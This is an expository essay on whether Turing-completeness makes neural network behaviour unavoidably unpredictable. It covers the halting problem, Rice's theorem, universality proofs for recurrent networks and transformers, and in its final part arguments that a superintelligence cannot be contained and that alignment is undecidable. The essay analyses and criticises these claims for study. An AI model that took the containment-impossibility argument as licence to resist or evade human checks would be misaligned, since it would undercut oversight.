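# Does Turing-completeness make unpredictable behaviour in neural networks unavoidable?

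## What the question asks and the computability theory behind it

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a large collection of numbers, which a training procedure has adjusted, and only a little on rules that a programmer wrote by hand. The people who build such networks often fail to foresee what they will do. Some authors think better engineering cannot cure this. They trace it to a result in mathematical logic from 1936, when Alan Turing proved that certain questions about computing machines have no general method of solution. Laid out in steps, their argument runs:

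1. Powerful neural networks are Turing-complete: given unlimited memory and time, they can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can.
2. The behaviour of Turing-complete systems is undecidable: there are yes-or-no questions about it for which no single procedure answers every instance correctly in finite time.
3. What is undecidable is unpredictable.
4. So unpredictable behaviour in powerful neural networks is unavoidable.

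Each premise is at least roughly true on some reading, but it is much less clear that all three are true if "Turing-complete" and "unpredictable" each keep the same meaning throughout.

### Turing machines and universal machines

In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) set out to describe exactly what a person does when calculating by rote with pencil and paper. His machine has a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol. It scans one square at a time. For each pair of state and scanned symbol, a finite table of rules lists what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. For example, a machine with two states can print 0101… forever. In state A it writes 0, moves right and enters state B; in state B it writes 1, moves right and returns to state A.

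A Turing machine's table of instructions is finite, but its tape and running time are unlimited. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains that this is so no function fails to count as computable merely because time or paper ran short. As a result, some functions are computable in theory but not in practice, because they would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could provide. The idealisation strengthens impossibility results, since if a machine with endless tape cannot do something, no real computer can. But it weakens claims that a real device is Turing-complete, because they always assume unlimited memory, which the device does not have.

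A table of rules is text, so one machine can work from the table of another. Turing wrote his tables in a code of seven symbols and then converted the code into digits; one of his machines for printing 0101… becomes a 47-digit number. He then designed a machine that starts with the code for any machine M on its tape and prints the same sequence that M would print. It keeps a running record of M's situation (its tape, state and position), searches the coded table for the rule that applies, and writes out the next situation. This is a universal machine, and the program on its tape is a guest program. Ordinary computers similarly run different software on the same hardware. To show that a new system is Turing-complete, it is enough to show that it can imitate a universal machine.

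A system needs surprisingly little to be Turing-complete. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, an online catalogue of systems that are Turing-complete by accident, includes the card game Magic: the Gathering, the x86 processor's instruction for copying data, and PowerPoint animations, if a user keeps clicking the only active button. It also includes Langton's ant, a marker that moves around a grid of black and white squares under two short rules. Christopher Langton suspected that his ant might be universal, and the proof came 14 years later.

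### The halting problem

No checker can determine in finite time, for every program, whether that program finishes or runs forever. Strachey (1965) published a short proof of this in a letter to a journal, having forgotten the proof Turing gave him in 1953.

Suppose that a checker T exists, so that for every program R, T(R) is true if R terminates and false if it does not. Now write a program P with a single instruction:

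> If T(P) is true, loop forever; otherwise stop.

If T(P) is true, P loops, and if T(P) is false, P stops. T is wrong about P either way, so no checker is right about every program.

Turing's own proof concerned a slightly different question, whether a machine goes on printing digits forever, but it reaches the same sort of contradiction. He assumed that a checker for this question existed and used it to build a machine that goes through all the coded descriptions of machines in order, picks out those that pass, and copies one digit from the output of each. When this machine reaches its own description, it has to compute its next digit by first computing that same digit, so it gets stuck, although its construction guaranteed that it would continue.

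Much of the later dispute turns on what exactly this rules out. With $D$ for a checking procedure and $p$ for a program, the theorem is

$$\neg\,\exists D\ \forall p:\ D \text{ answers correctly on } p,$$

which is the same as

$$\forall D\ \exists p:\ D \text{ fails on } p.$$

Every checker fails on some program, but which program depends on the checker (Strachey's P contains T). No single program on a fixed input can defeat every checker. The program either halts on that input or does not, so either the procedure that always answers "yes" or the one that always answers "no" is correct about it. Decidability requires only that a correct procedure exist, even if nobody knows which one it is, so only infinite families of questions can be undecidable.

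The halting problem is undecidable even for one fixed universal machine that is given different programs as input. People who dismiss the theorem sometimes overlook this. An algorithm that could decide whether this machine halts on any given input could also decide whether any program halts, which no algorithm can do.

### Rice's theorem

In his 1951 dissertation, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that the halting problem is typical of questions about what programs compute. Rice's theorem states that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the function that program computes has a given non-trivial property. The function is the pairing of inputs with outputs, regardless of how the code is written. A property is non-trivial if some programs compute functions that have it and others compute functions that lack it.

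The proof is a reduction: it turns a solution of the new problem into a solution of the halting problem. Take the property "returns the square of its input", and suppose that a procedure S infallibly detects the programs that have it. To find out whether some program *a* halts on an input *i*, write a new program *t*, which accepts a number *n* and does two things:

1. run *a* on *i* and ignore the result;
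2. return *n*².

If *a* halts on *i*, then *t* squares every number. If *a* runs forever, *t* never reaches its second line and returns nothing. So *t* is a squaring program exactly when *a* halts on *i*, and applying S to the text of *t* would determine whether *a* halts on *i* without running *t*. Since no program can decide halting in general, S does not exist. The proof does not depend on squaring. The second line can be any program with the property in question, as long as a program that never returns anything lacks that property. If a program that never returns anything has the property, the same proof works for the opposite property.

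"Never reveals the password, whatever the input" is a property of this kind, and so are most properties one would want to guarantee in an AI system. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that safety in general is also such a property, since it concerns what a system does rather than its source code.

The theorem rules out less than its wording suggests. We can decide whether a program halts within five steps by running it for five steps. The theorem also doesn't apply to a checker that may answer "don't know", or to one that accepts only programs written in a restricted form or supplied with a proof of correctness. A procedure that tries all inputs in parallel, a few steps at a time, will eventually catch any program that reveals the password, but no procedure can do this and also recognise every program that never will.

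### What "Turing-complete" means for a neural network

A neural network turns lists of numbers into other lists of numbers through a series of layers. In a simple layer, each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, followed by a fixed operation such as replacing negative values with zero. The multipliers and constants are the network's weights, and the plan of the layers is its architecture. Training starts from mostly arbitrary weights and adjusts them in small steps to bring the outputs closer to the desired ones on many examples. After training, the weights usually stay fixed. A language model is a network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces the next one. Most current language models are transformers, an architecture in which each position in the text can use information from the positions before it. Autoregressive decoding produces text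 one token at a time, adding each output to the input for the next step, until a special stop token appears, which may never happen. This loop matters for universality because it lets the amount of computation grow with the length of the output.

The statement that such a thing is Turing-complete can mean at least three things.

The claim that neural networks are Turing-complete may be about an architecture, meaning that for every program, some setting of the weights makes the network compute what the program computes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a proof of this kind, that the transformer architecture can simulate a Turing machine. Such a claim doesn't determine what any particular network does, much as being able to write any program in Python doesn't determine what a given Python script does.

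A stronger claim is that a single network with fixed weights can run any program supplied in its input. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, prove that such a transformer exists. For every computable function, some finite prompt makes their transformer compute it on inputs of any length. They construct the weights rather than train them and assume exact arithmetic, and the number of digits this needs grows slowly with the length of the input and of the computation. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) extends the claim to a released product, Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001, under a modified form of decoding.

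Finally, the claim may concern a deployed machine with the memory it actually has. In that sense it is false, as it would be for any laptop. According to *Large Language Models and the Extended Church-Turing Thesis* (2024), a single language model cannot simulate an arbitrary Turing machine because it is a finite-state device. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (2026) gives a short proof. The vocabulary and the context (the stretch of text the model processes at once) are both finite, so there are finitely many possible contexts, and each can be treated as a state of a finite machine. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) adds chance to this description, treating the model as a system that moves among finitely many states with fixed probabilities.

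The second and third claims disagree largely about which memory to count. Turing's machine scans one square at a time, so a short context does not by itself prevent universality, provided that text outside the context is stored and later returned to it. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) meets this condition by adding new tokens to the end of a string that serves as memory and can grow without limit. *Position* (2026) likewise holds that the Turing-completeness of autoregressive transformers depends heavily on context management. The same network may therefore be universal with unlimited external storage but not in a chat window that discards old text.

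Whether premise 2 holds depends on the case. Where there is a mechanical way to turn programs into weights, Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can sort all possible weight settings by the function they compute. For a single universal network, the undecidability of the halting problem means that no procedure can predict, for every prompt, whether the output will end. Premise 2 fails for a deployed machine with finitely many states and no randomness. Such a machine must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever, so anyone who watches it for long enough can tell whether it will stop. This may take longer than the age of the universe, but that is a practical limit and does not make the question undecidable.

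### What "unpredictable" means

In the strict sense, "unpredictable" means undecidable, as above. A second sense is computational irreducibility, the claim that no method finds a system's outcome substantially faster than running the system. The two senses differ. Whether a program halts within a trillion steps is decidable, since one can run it for a trillion steps, but there may be no quicker way to find out. Someone with a copy of an irreducible system can still predict what it will do by running the copy first.

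People who call behaviour unpredictable often just mean that predicting it, even with a shortcut, would take more time or memory than anyone has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this gap between theory and practice. Unlike undecidability, the gap depends on budgets and hardware.

Behaviour can also be unpredictable in the sense that it surprises someone, which depends on what that person knows. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* acknowledges that surprise "may differ from person to person". Even a table with ten entries can surprise someone who has not looked at it. A language model that picks its tokens partly at random will surprise everyone in the details, whether or not it is Turing-complete, because nobody can predict the random choices. Conversely, a universal machine running a program that prints zeros forever will not surprise anyone who knows the program.

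People who complain that AI is unpredictable usually mean that it surprises them, or sometimes that predicting it takes a lot of computation. Premise 2 establishes undecidability. Premise 3 has to connect undecidability to those complaints, and it has the least mathematical support of the premises.

The conclusion that unpredictable behaviour is unavoidable can also be read in two ways. The weaker reading is that, for any given method of prediction, some system will do something the method fails to predict. This is close to a theorem if we assume unlimited memory. The stronger reading, that every powerful network will behave unpredictably, does not follow. PowerPoint is Turing-complete if a user keeps clicking, yet most slide shows are easy to predict. To support the stronger claim about a neural network, one needs a further fact about that network and the inputs it will receive.

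The weak claim, that some exceptional input exists, can still be a practical worry for a system that takes prompts from strangers, because an attacker who controls the input will look for that exception. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* argues that, in software security, a little control over the input can often be extended to full programmability, turning a small, predictable system into one that could do anything.

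### Who accepts which premise

*Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025) accepts the whole argument. It derives from universality and mathematical incompleteness that a sufficiently advanced AI "will inherently explore behaviours outside predictable constraints". *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* assumes premise 1 and endorses premise 2, but its conclusion is about verification, which is narrower than prediction. It calls any non-trivial alignment property of "a Turing-complete AGI" undecidable. Rice's theorem, however, is about all programs, so a conclusion about one system needs an extra step. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) stays closer to the theorem. It targets claims that, taken at face value, would require deciding a property of arbitrary programs, and concludes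 that such guarantees can never be total.

Those who describe language models as finite-state devices deny premise 1 for any machine that could be built. One can instead accept premise 1 for an idealised machine but deny that premise 2 applies to a particular network with known weights and a limited range of uses. One can also accept premise 2 but reject premise 3, arguing that predicting what a system will probably do does not require a procedure that is right about every program.

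One can also accept all three premises and still dispute the word "unavoidable", since designers can choose not to build a Turing-complete system. Researchers have developed deliberately weaker programming languages, in which it may be easy to prove that a program terminates or uses a bounded amount of memory. However, many programs cannot be written in these languages.

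## How neural networks are shown to be Turing-complete

A Turing machine has unlimited tape, but a neural network has a fixed number of units and weights. Any proof that neural networks are Turing-complete must therefore specify where the tape is stored. The older proofs encode it in the digits of a single number. Most proofs about transformers use the text the model has already produced as the tape. Some recent ones store the tape outside the network, in a string that a simple program passes to the network a few symbols at a time.

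### A stack inside one number

Siegelmann and Sontag (1991), in *Turing Computability with Neural Nets*, proved that a recurrent network with fewer than 100,000 units can simulate a universal Turing machine. In a recurrent network, the units feed their values back to one another at every time step. Each unit in this one takes a weighted sum of the other units' values, adds a constant and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. Siegelmann and Sontag define the clipping as

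$$\sigma(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x < 0 \\ x & \text{if } 0 \le x \le 1 \\ 1 & \text{if } x > 1 \end{cases}$$

The 1991 construction was exponentially slower than the machine it simulated, because it stored numbers in unary, as tally marks. The 1992 conference paper *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* removed the slowdown, using a network of only about 1,000 units. The journal version, Siegelmann and Sontag (1995), has the same title. Later constructions used as few as 25 units.

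The faster networks store their memory in stacks. A stack is a pile where items can only be added to or taken off the top. Two stacks can replace a tape. One holds everything to the left of the head, with the nearest square on top, and the other holds the scanned square and everything to its right. Moving the head one square to the right means taking the top item off the right-hand stack and putting it on the left-hand one.

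A whole stack of bits $w_1, w_2, \ldots$ (top bit first) fits into the value of one unit, as the number

$$q = \sum_i \frac{2w_i + 1}{4^i}.$$

The number 0 represents an empty stack. A stack with 1 on top and 0 beneath it is represented by 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16, which is 0.31 in base 4. Every other stack is also written in base 4, with a 3 for each one and a 1 for each zero.

The network can work on this number with clipped linear steps alone:

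- To read the top bit, compute $\sigma(4q - 2)$. For 13/16 this is $\sigma(1.25) = 1$. If the top bit is 0, then $q$ is below 1/2, so $4q - 2$ is negative and the result is 0.
- To remove the top bit, compute $\sigma(4q - 2w_1 - 1)$. For 13/16 this is 3.25 − 3 = 1/4, which is the code for a stack holding a single 0.
- To add a bit $b$, compute $q/4 + (2b+1)/4$. Adding 1 to the stack 1/4 gives 1/16 + 3/4, which is 13/16 again.

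In the base-4 code, all stacks with 0 on top lie between 1/4 and 1/2, and all stacks with 1 on top lie between 3/4 and 1. A clipped linear function can read the top bit by climbing from 0 to 1 in the gap between 1/2 and 3/4. Ordinary binary fractions leave no such gap. The stack 1 would be 1/2, and the stack 0111…1 would approach 1/2 from below as it grew. Because a clipped linear function has no jumps, no fixed weights could return 1 for the first stack and 0 for the second at every length. The base-4 code is less compact than binary because it uses two binary digits for each stored bit, so a number with 64 binary places holds a stack of 32 bits.

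The network must also choose between operations, for example removing a bit only when the machine's rule requires it. It can do this by clipping, using a control signal $f$ that is 0 or 1. For any new value $x$ between 0 and 1, $\sigma(x + f - 1)$ equals $x$ when $f$ is 1 and 0 when $f$ is 0. This is the same result as multiplying $x$ by $f$. Earlier literature had held that such multiplications were necessary, but the 1992 paper showed that clipping can replace them.

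The result applies to a single network with fixed weights. The program it simulates is supplied as part of one unit's starting value. The network needs exact arithmetic, with as many digits as the tape has symbols. Removing a bit from the stack multiplies the stored number by four, along with any rounding error, so even a tiny error eventually corrupts the top of the stack. With a fixed number of digits, the network is a finite-state machine.

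### Transformers that use their own output as memory

Pérez, Barceló and Marinković (2021), in *Attention is Turing Complete*, studied the original form of the transformer, in which an encoder reads the input and a decoder produces the output. Their transformer generates one output for each step of the Turing machine it simulates. Each output encodes the machine's state, the symbol it has written and the direction in which the head moves, according to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026).

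These outputs determine the tape, although it is never written out. The head's position is the number of moves to the right minus the number of moves to the left. The symbol under the head is whatever the machine last wrote on that square, or the original input if it has never written there. To find these, the network has to search and combine its earlier outputs. Attention is suited to this because each position scores the positions before it and averages their contents, weighted by the scores.

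Averaging also makes precision a problem. An average over $i$ positions involves fractions such as $1/i$, and 1/1000 differs from 1/1001 by only about a millionth. The longer the computation, the more digits the network needs to keep such values apart. *Attention is Turing Complete* allows arbitrary precision. Later papers describe this assumption differently. *Position* lists the precision as unbounded, whereas *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* counts the digits needed for fractions of the form $1/i$ as growing only logarithmically with the context length, even where the original proof does not work out the rounding errors.

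The theorem that people often shorten to "transformers are Turing-complete" applies to transformers with average-hard attention, position embeddings and intermediate steps, according to the lecture slides *Transformers and Turing Machines* (Chiang, Rawski and colleagues, 2024). Average-hard attention gives all the weight to the position with the highest score, or splits it equally if there is a tie. Deployed models use softmax attention, which gives every position some weight. Jiang and colleagues (2026) have since published a proof for softmax transformers, but *Position* lists it too as requiring unbounded precision.

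The condition about intermediate steps is the most important of these, as work by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal shows. A transformer applies the same number of layers whether the input has ten tokens or ten thousand, so in a single pass it can do only a fixed number of operations one after another. As Li and Wang (2025) summarise in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, transformers without intermediate steps can solve only problems that can be solved by shallow circuits, which are networks of logic gates with few layers. If they can write intermediate text of polynomial length in the size of the input, they can solve every problem that an ordinary algorithm solves in polynomial time. These results assume that precision or the size of the internal vectors grows with the logarithm of the input length, and that the window covers the whole text.

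A transformer needs more than a little intermediate text to be Turing-complete. Qiu and colleagues point out that if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, a transformer cannot solve the hardest problems in the class NL, such as deciding whether a path leads from one point of a directed network to another. This assumes that NL is larger than the class L, which is widely believed but unproven. So a transformer that answers in one pass is far from Turing-complete, but the same weights can compute far more when the model may write intermediate text before it answers.

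Merrill and Sabharwal also extended the Turing-completeness proof to decoder-only transformers, the kind behind most language models. They had to change the architecture slightly. In their version, each position can attend only to earlier positions, not to itself, and each vector passes through an additional projection before normalisation.

These claims are about an architecture. Qiu and colleagues make the stronger claim that a single transformer is Turing-complete, with weights that take up the same number of bits however long the computation is. They acknowledge that practical transformers have a bounded context window and use softmax, and that training may not find such a transformer even though one exists.

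### Constant precision, at a cost in steps

Li and Wang removed the need for growing precision. They start from the Post machine, which has a queue instead of a tape. At each step it removes a symbol from the front of the queue and may add one at the back. A transformer with a sliding window already does something close to this. The oldest token in the window is the front of the queue, and each new token joins the back and pushes the oldest one out. In their construction, each token represents a symbol together with the machine's current state, so the network can always read both from fixed positions in the window.

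As the computation grows, the window has to grow too, but the number of weights stays the same and no number needs more digits. Li and Wang prove that a constant-size transformer with a window of length $s$ can solve the same problems as a Turing machine with $s$ squares of tape, up to a constant factor. This window can be much shorter than in earlier proofs, which needed one as long as the whole computation. A Sokoban solver, for example, needs to remember only the current position, although finding the solution may take an enormous number of moves.

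This simulation is slow because a queue gives access to only one end. When the Turing machine moves its head left, the transformer has to cycle through the queue to reach the neighbouring square. A computation with $t$ steps and $s$ squares takes on the order of $t \times s$ tokens, so a million steps on a thousand squares could take a billion tokens.

In a second paper, *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2025), Li and Wang use many queues of different sizes. Most operations touch only the small queues, and the costly transfers to the large ones are rare. For a machine with $k$ tapes, the number of tokens per step falls from $s$ to

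$$O\!\left(s^{6k/K}\right),$$

where $K$ is the number of attention heads per layer times the number of layers. With two tapes and $K = 120$, the exponent is 0.1, so a thousand squares would cost a factor of about 2 per step instead of 1,000, leaving constant factors aside. Each position also needs to attend to only a few earlier tokens, at distances that grow geometrically.

Both constructions can simulate a universal machine, so a single transformer can run programs given in its prompt. One could dispute that it is really a single transformer, because extending the context window requires adjusting the positional encoding, the part that represents how far apart two tokens are.

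*Position* makes this a general objection. It argues that most proofs describe a family of transformers, with a larger window or higher precision for longer inputs, whereas a deployed model has one window and one precision. It compares these families to families of circuits. For any program with a time limit, one circuit can give the program's answers on inputs of length 10, another on inputs of length 11, and so on, but this doesn't make any one circuit universal. By this standard, the proofs of Pérez, Merrill and Sabharwal, Qiu, and Li and Wang are useful results about how resources must grow, but they don't show that any fixed system is Turing-complete.

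Comparing Li and Wang's transformer to a family of circuits seems too harsh. Such a family may have a different design at each length, with no rule that generates the designs. The transformer keeps the same weights at every length, and only its positional encoding changes, following an explicit formula. Lengthening its window is therefore closer to giving a computer more memory than to building a new computer. The objection does hold for released products, though, since nobody extends a deployed model's window whenever a computation needs more room.

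### A rule table and an outer loop

*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Alex Lewandowski, Marlos Machado and Dale Schuurmans, January 2026) avoids this problem by keeping the network fixed, including its window and precision, and letting only the string outside it grow.

These proofs rely on the Lag system, a very simple kind of computer that Hao Wang introduced in 1963. A Lag system has a string of symbols and a finite list of rules. At each step it reads the first few symbols, finds the rule that matches them, adds that rule's output to the end of the string and deletes the first symbol. If the rule for *ab* is to output *c*, then the string *abd* becomes *bdc*. Symbols added to the end eventually reach the front, so the string works as a circular queue.

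If every rule outputs exactly one symbol, the string never gets longer, and the system can do only what a Turing machine can do on a tape about as long as the input. A universal system therefore needs some rules that output two symbols. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, an earlier paper by Schuurmans with Hanjun Dai and Francesco Zanini, proved that reading two symbols and writing one or two is enough to simulate any Turing machine.

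The next step is to choose a universal Turing machine. Both papers use one by Turlough Neary and Damien Woods with 15 states and 2 tape symbols, whose table has at most 30 entries. The Lag system needs many more rules because it has no separate controller to store the machine's state, so the symbols in its string must encode it. The 2024 version has 2,027 rules over 262 symbols. The 2026 version has 1,857 rules over 249 symbols, and all but 14 of the rules output a single symbol.

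What remains is to make a language model apply the rules. An outer loop does the following:

1. Take the first two symbols of the string and place them after a fixed system prompt.
2. Run the model until it produces a special halt symbol.
3. Add the one or two symbols it produced to the end of the string, leaving out the halt symbol.
4. Move one symbol along the string and repeat.

The model only ever receives the system prompt and two symbols, so there are 1,857 cases to check. If the model gets each one right and always gives the same answer to the same input, then by induction it will get every step of a computation of any length right, so a finite test supports a claim about infinitely many programs. To make the answers repeatable, the experimenters fixed all random seeds and always took the model's most probable token.

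The 2024 paper reported success with a Gemini 1.5 Pro model. Google has since withdrawn the Gemini model the team used to test the 1,857-rule version, so nobody can repeat that test. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore turned to Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct, whose weights Meta has released. They wrote each symbol as a pair of ordinary tokens and searched for a system prompt by automated trial and error, feeding back the rules the model got wrong. With the final prompt, the model executed all 1,857 rules correctly.

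They then tried untrained networks with random weights. Instead of a system prompt, they used a codebook, which assigns an input vector to each of the Lag system's symbols. One small network, the encoder, produced the vectors, and another, the decoder, translated vectors back into symbols. They kept the random network frozen and trained the encoder and decoder until the three together executed all 1,857 rules correctly.

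Lewandowski and colleagues tested three architectures, each with 30 random initialisations: an attention network, a recurrent network and a "meta network" that updates its own weights as it reads a sequence. Once the vectors had 64 dimensions, every run succeeded within the limit of 20,000 training iterations, and some needed only about 1,000. The team concludes that training makes a language model easier to program, because people can use natural language instead of a specially constructed code, but does not create the model's ability to compute.

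### How much the loop and the codebook do

The loop supplies the unlimited memory, selects which two symbols the network receives and puts the answer in the right place. The network acts as a lookup table with 1,857 entries. An actual table, such as a Python dictionary, could replace it, and the same computations would run much faster. Any component that can reliably look up 1,857 pairs becomes part of a universal computer when put in this loop.

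The result is still legitimate even though the network doesn't supply its own tape, because a Turing machine's finite table doesn't either. If it had to, no computer would count as Turing-complete. The loop is about as simple as a mechanism for moving along a tape can be, and it never interprets the symbols. Schuurmans and his co-authors had criticised an earlier result, in which a language model used an external memory, because the surrounding software parsed the model's output and so did some of the computing. That criticism applies much less to their own loop.

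The source of the table is more important. In the Llama experiment, the people who wrote the system prompt supplied the program, because the prompt contains the full list of rules. The model has to find the right entry in this long prompt and copy out its answer, 1,857 times without a mistake, which is good evidence of accurate retrieval.

With the random networks, the table comes from the codebook, which training fits to the rules. The encoder handles one symbol at a time, so the frozen network has to combine the two symbols in a pair. But training can adjust about 16,000 coordinates (249 symbols with 64 dimensions each) to satisfy only 1,857 rules. The random network mixes two vectors in some complicated way, and training searches for vectors that it maps to the right places.

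The claim that random networks are universal "before training" therefore needs a qualification, because the untrained network computes only as part of a system that has been trained. A useful control would replace the 1,857 rules with an arbitrary table of the same size. If training found a codebook just as easily, the experiment would show that random networks can store lookup tables with the help of a trained code, and their universality would come from the choice of table. Another control would replace the language model between the encoder and decoder with something much simpler.

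The loop also differs from how people normally use a language model. In ordinary decoding, a new token goes directly after the text the model has just read. In this loop, the model reads only the first two symbols of a string that may be millions of symbols long, and the new token goes at the end. The 2024 paper concedes that this "might seem peculiar", given that the model learned to predict the very next token. Both papers note that their decoding matches ordinary decoding when the whole string fits in the window, but the universal Lag system has a window of two symbols, so the two methods differ in any interesting computation.

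This weakens one of Lewandowski and colleagues' conclusions. They argue that since language models are universal, their failures at planning or mathematics cannot be due to inherent computational limits and must, in principle, be failures to find the right prompt. Their proof guarantees that for every computable task, some starting string produces the right answer when the loop runs the model on it, but it doesn't guarantee that any prompt would do so in a chat window.

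### What the surrounding software adds

*Position* uses the term "context manager" for the software that selects the model's next input. The paper allows only simple managers, which can add tokens to a string, remove them and slide a window, but cannot run their own algorithms. It shows that different managers lead to very different results with the same transformer.

One common method is summarisation. Coding assistants such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI have commands that replace the earlier part of a long session with a short summary. *Position* models this as a system that reads its input from beginning to end and carries forward only a summary of bounded length. Such a system has a constant amount of memory, whatever the model's weights, so it cannot recognise arbitrarily long palindromes or check the addition of two arbitrarily long binary numbers.

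If the manager instead appends each new token to the end of the full string, as in the Lag loop with one output symbol per step, the system is exactly as powerful as a Turing machine whose memory is proportional to the length of the input. The transformer can be tiny, since *Position* proves that a single layer with a window of two tokens can reproduce any table that maps two symbols to one. Allowing two output symbols per step makes the system Turing-complete, as in the 2024 paper. *Position* accepts that result, so its criticism does not refute this line of work, but it does suggest that universality comes largely from how the system handles its context.

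If the manager can run Python programs for the model, the whole system is Turing-complete whatever the transformer does, because Python is. Many current AI agents can run code, so they are Turing-complete if we treat their memory as unlimited, but we may learn nothing about the neural network from that.

The table lists what each result assumes and which claim it supports. None of the results shows that a deployed machine is Turing-complete with only the memory it has.

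| Result | What it assumes | What it shows to be Turing-complete |
|---|---|---|
| Siegelmann and Sontag | Exact fractions, with digits that grow with the tape | One recurrent network with fixed weights |
| *Attention is Turing Complete* | Arbitrary precision, average-hard attention, a window covering the whole run | The transformer architecture |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Precision that grows logarithmically, a window covering the whole run, a modified architecture | The decoder-only transformer architecture |
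| Qiu and colleagues | Precision that grows logarithmically, a growing window | One transformer with fixed weights, programmed by its prompt |
| Li and Wang | Constant precision, a window that grows with the memory needed, many extra steps | The architecture, and one transformer if its positional encoding may be adjusted |
| Lewandowski and colleagues, Llama 4 | An outer loop with an unlimited string, a prompt containing all 1,857 rules | One trained network with fixed weights, together with the loop |
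| Lewandowski and colleagues, random networks | The same loop, a codebook trained on the rules | One untrained network, together with the loop and the codebook |

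## The case that universal computation makes unpredictability unavoidable

Several authors start from universality and argue that nobody can reliably foresee what a powerful AI system will do. Some use undecidability, showing that a method for perfectly answering some question about AI, such as whether a system will harm anyone, would also solve the halting problem. Others use computational irreducibility, the lack of any shortcut to a system's outcome. Irreducibility doesn't require unlimited memory, so it applies more easily to real machines, but mathematicians have proved less about it.

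### A perfect harm-checker would solve the halting problem

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) apply the halting problem to superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than any human. They ask whether people could contain such an agent, which means stopping it whenever it would do harm and letting it act otherwise. To make the task as easy as possible, they assume that someone has already written a perfectly reliable set of control strategies in a precise programming language.

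In the containment argument, the agent is a program R that receives an input D, the state of the world, and acts on the world according to its output. Containment requires two procedures. Harm(R, D) determines whether running R on D will harm humans. Control(R, D) blocks the run if Harm returns true and allows it otherwise. Control is easy to write if Harm exists, so containment depends on whether Harm can exist.

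To show that it cannot, they describe a program called HaltHarm. Its input is a Turing machine T together with an input I for that machine, and it does two things:

1. run T on I;
2. run HarmHumans(), a program that harms humans and takes a finite time.

The first step harms nobody, because T is isolated from the outside world. HaltHarm reaches the second step, which does harm, only if T halts on I. So HaltHarm harms humans exactly when T halts on I, and applying Harm to HaltHarm would solve the halting problem. Since the halting problem is unsolvable, no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will harm humans.

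This proof resembles the proof of Rice's theorem, with harm in place of squaring. Its advantage is that HaltHarm stays the same and only the input changes, whereas the proof of Rice's theorem uses a new program for each case. So even for this single program, no procedure can predict for every input whether it will cause harm.

### From HaltHarm to superintelligence

HaltHarm is a strange program that nobody would want to run, so Alfonseca and colleagues add an assumption to connect it with superintelligence. They say that because the agent and the world are both arbitrarily complex, R must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, and D must include every input such a machine can run. They also assume that R's programming language contains at least one operation that harms humans in a finite time. From this they conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

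Their conclusion depends on this assumption, because without it the theorem concerns programs in general and has no special bearing on superintelligence.

The argument has a gap even if the assumption is granted. A machine that runs any guest program it receives but never uses its harmful operation satisfies the assumption as worded, yet a checker that always answers "harmless" is right about this machine on every input. The argument needs a machine that, on suitable inputs, runs T and then does harm if T halts. The most plausible candidate is probably a system that follows any instruction. Someone could tell it to run T on I and then do something terrible, and a perfect checker would have to determine whether T halts. The assumption then requires both computing power and a system that wouldn't reliably refuse.

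The proof also puts no time limit on the harm. HaltHarm counts as harmful even if T runs for longer than the age of the universe before it halts. Whether HaltHarm will harm anyone within the next century is decidable, like any question about halting within a fixed number of steps, though checking might take a century.

Alfonseca and colleagues claim less about practice than their title suggests. They point out that many individual programs are predictable despite the halting theorem. They also note that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety. Nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone won't set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, but everyone is confident that it won't. They accept that approximate checking is possible, though they write that even in the best case we would have to live with "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate".

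This is a large concession, because most people would call programs predictable if a checker were wrong about only one in a billion. But an error rate is an average, and an adversary can look for the cases the checker gets wrong. A tiny error rate also wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks one mistake about a superintelligence could be fatal. Alfonseca and colleagues are mainly concerned with that fear, since they close by claiming that one AI cannot guarantee zero risk of catastrophe from another.

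The paper uses busy beavers to illustrate how hard checking can be. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that starts on a blank tape, eventually halts, and leaves more symbols than any other halting machine with the same number of states. The five-state champion runs for 47,176,870 steps and leaves 4,098 symbols. The best six-state machine known when the paper was written runs for more than 10^36534 steps. For any number of states, some method identifies the busy beavers, but the methods must become more complex without limit as the number of states grows.

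Alfonseca and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that a superintelligence would be even harder to check than a busy beaver, because it would have far more states. But a program with more states isn't necessarily harder to predict. A busy beaver is by definition the most extreme machine of its size, and a much larger program can be trivial to predict, such as one that prints a million stored sentences and stops.

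Other papers extend the undecidability argument to further properties. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) uses Rice's theorem to argue that inner alignment (whether a model pursues the objective its designers specified) is undecidable. However, it proposes machines that are certain to halt as a decidable special case.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

A system might change its own code after a checker has approved it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* argues that this makes lasting guarantees impossible. It represents self-modification as a fixed rule that turns the text of any program into the text of its successor. For a large class of such rules, it uses Rice's theorem to prove that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program and its successor are either both safe or both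 unsafe.

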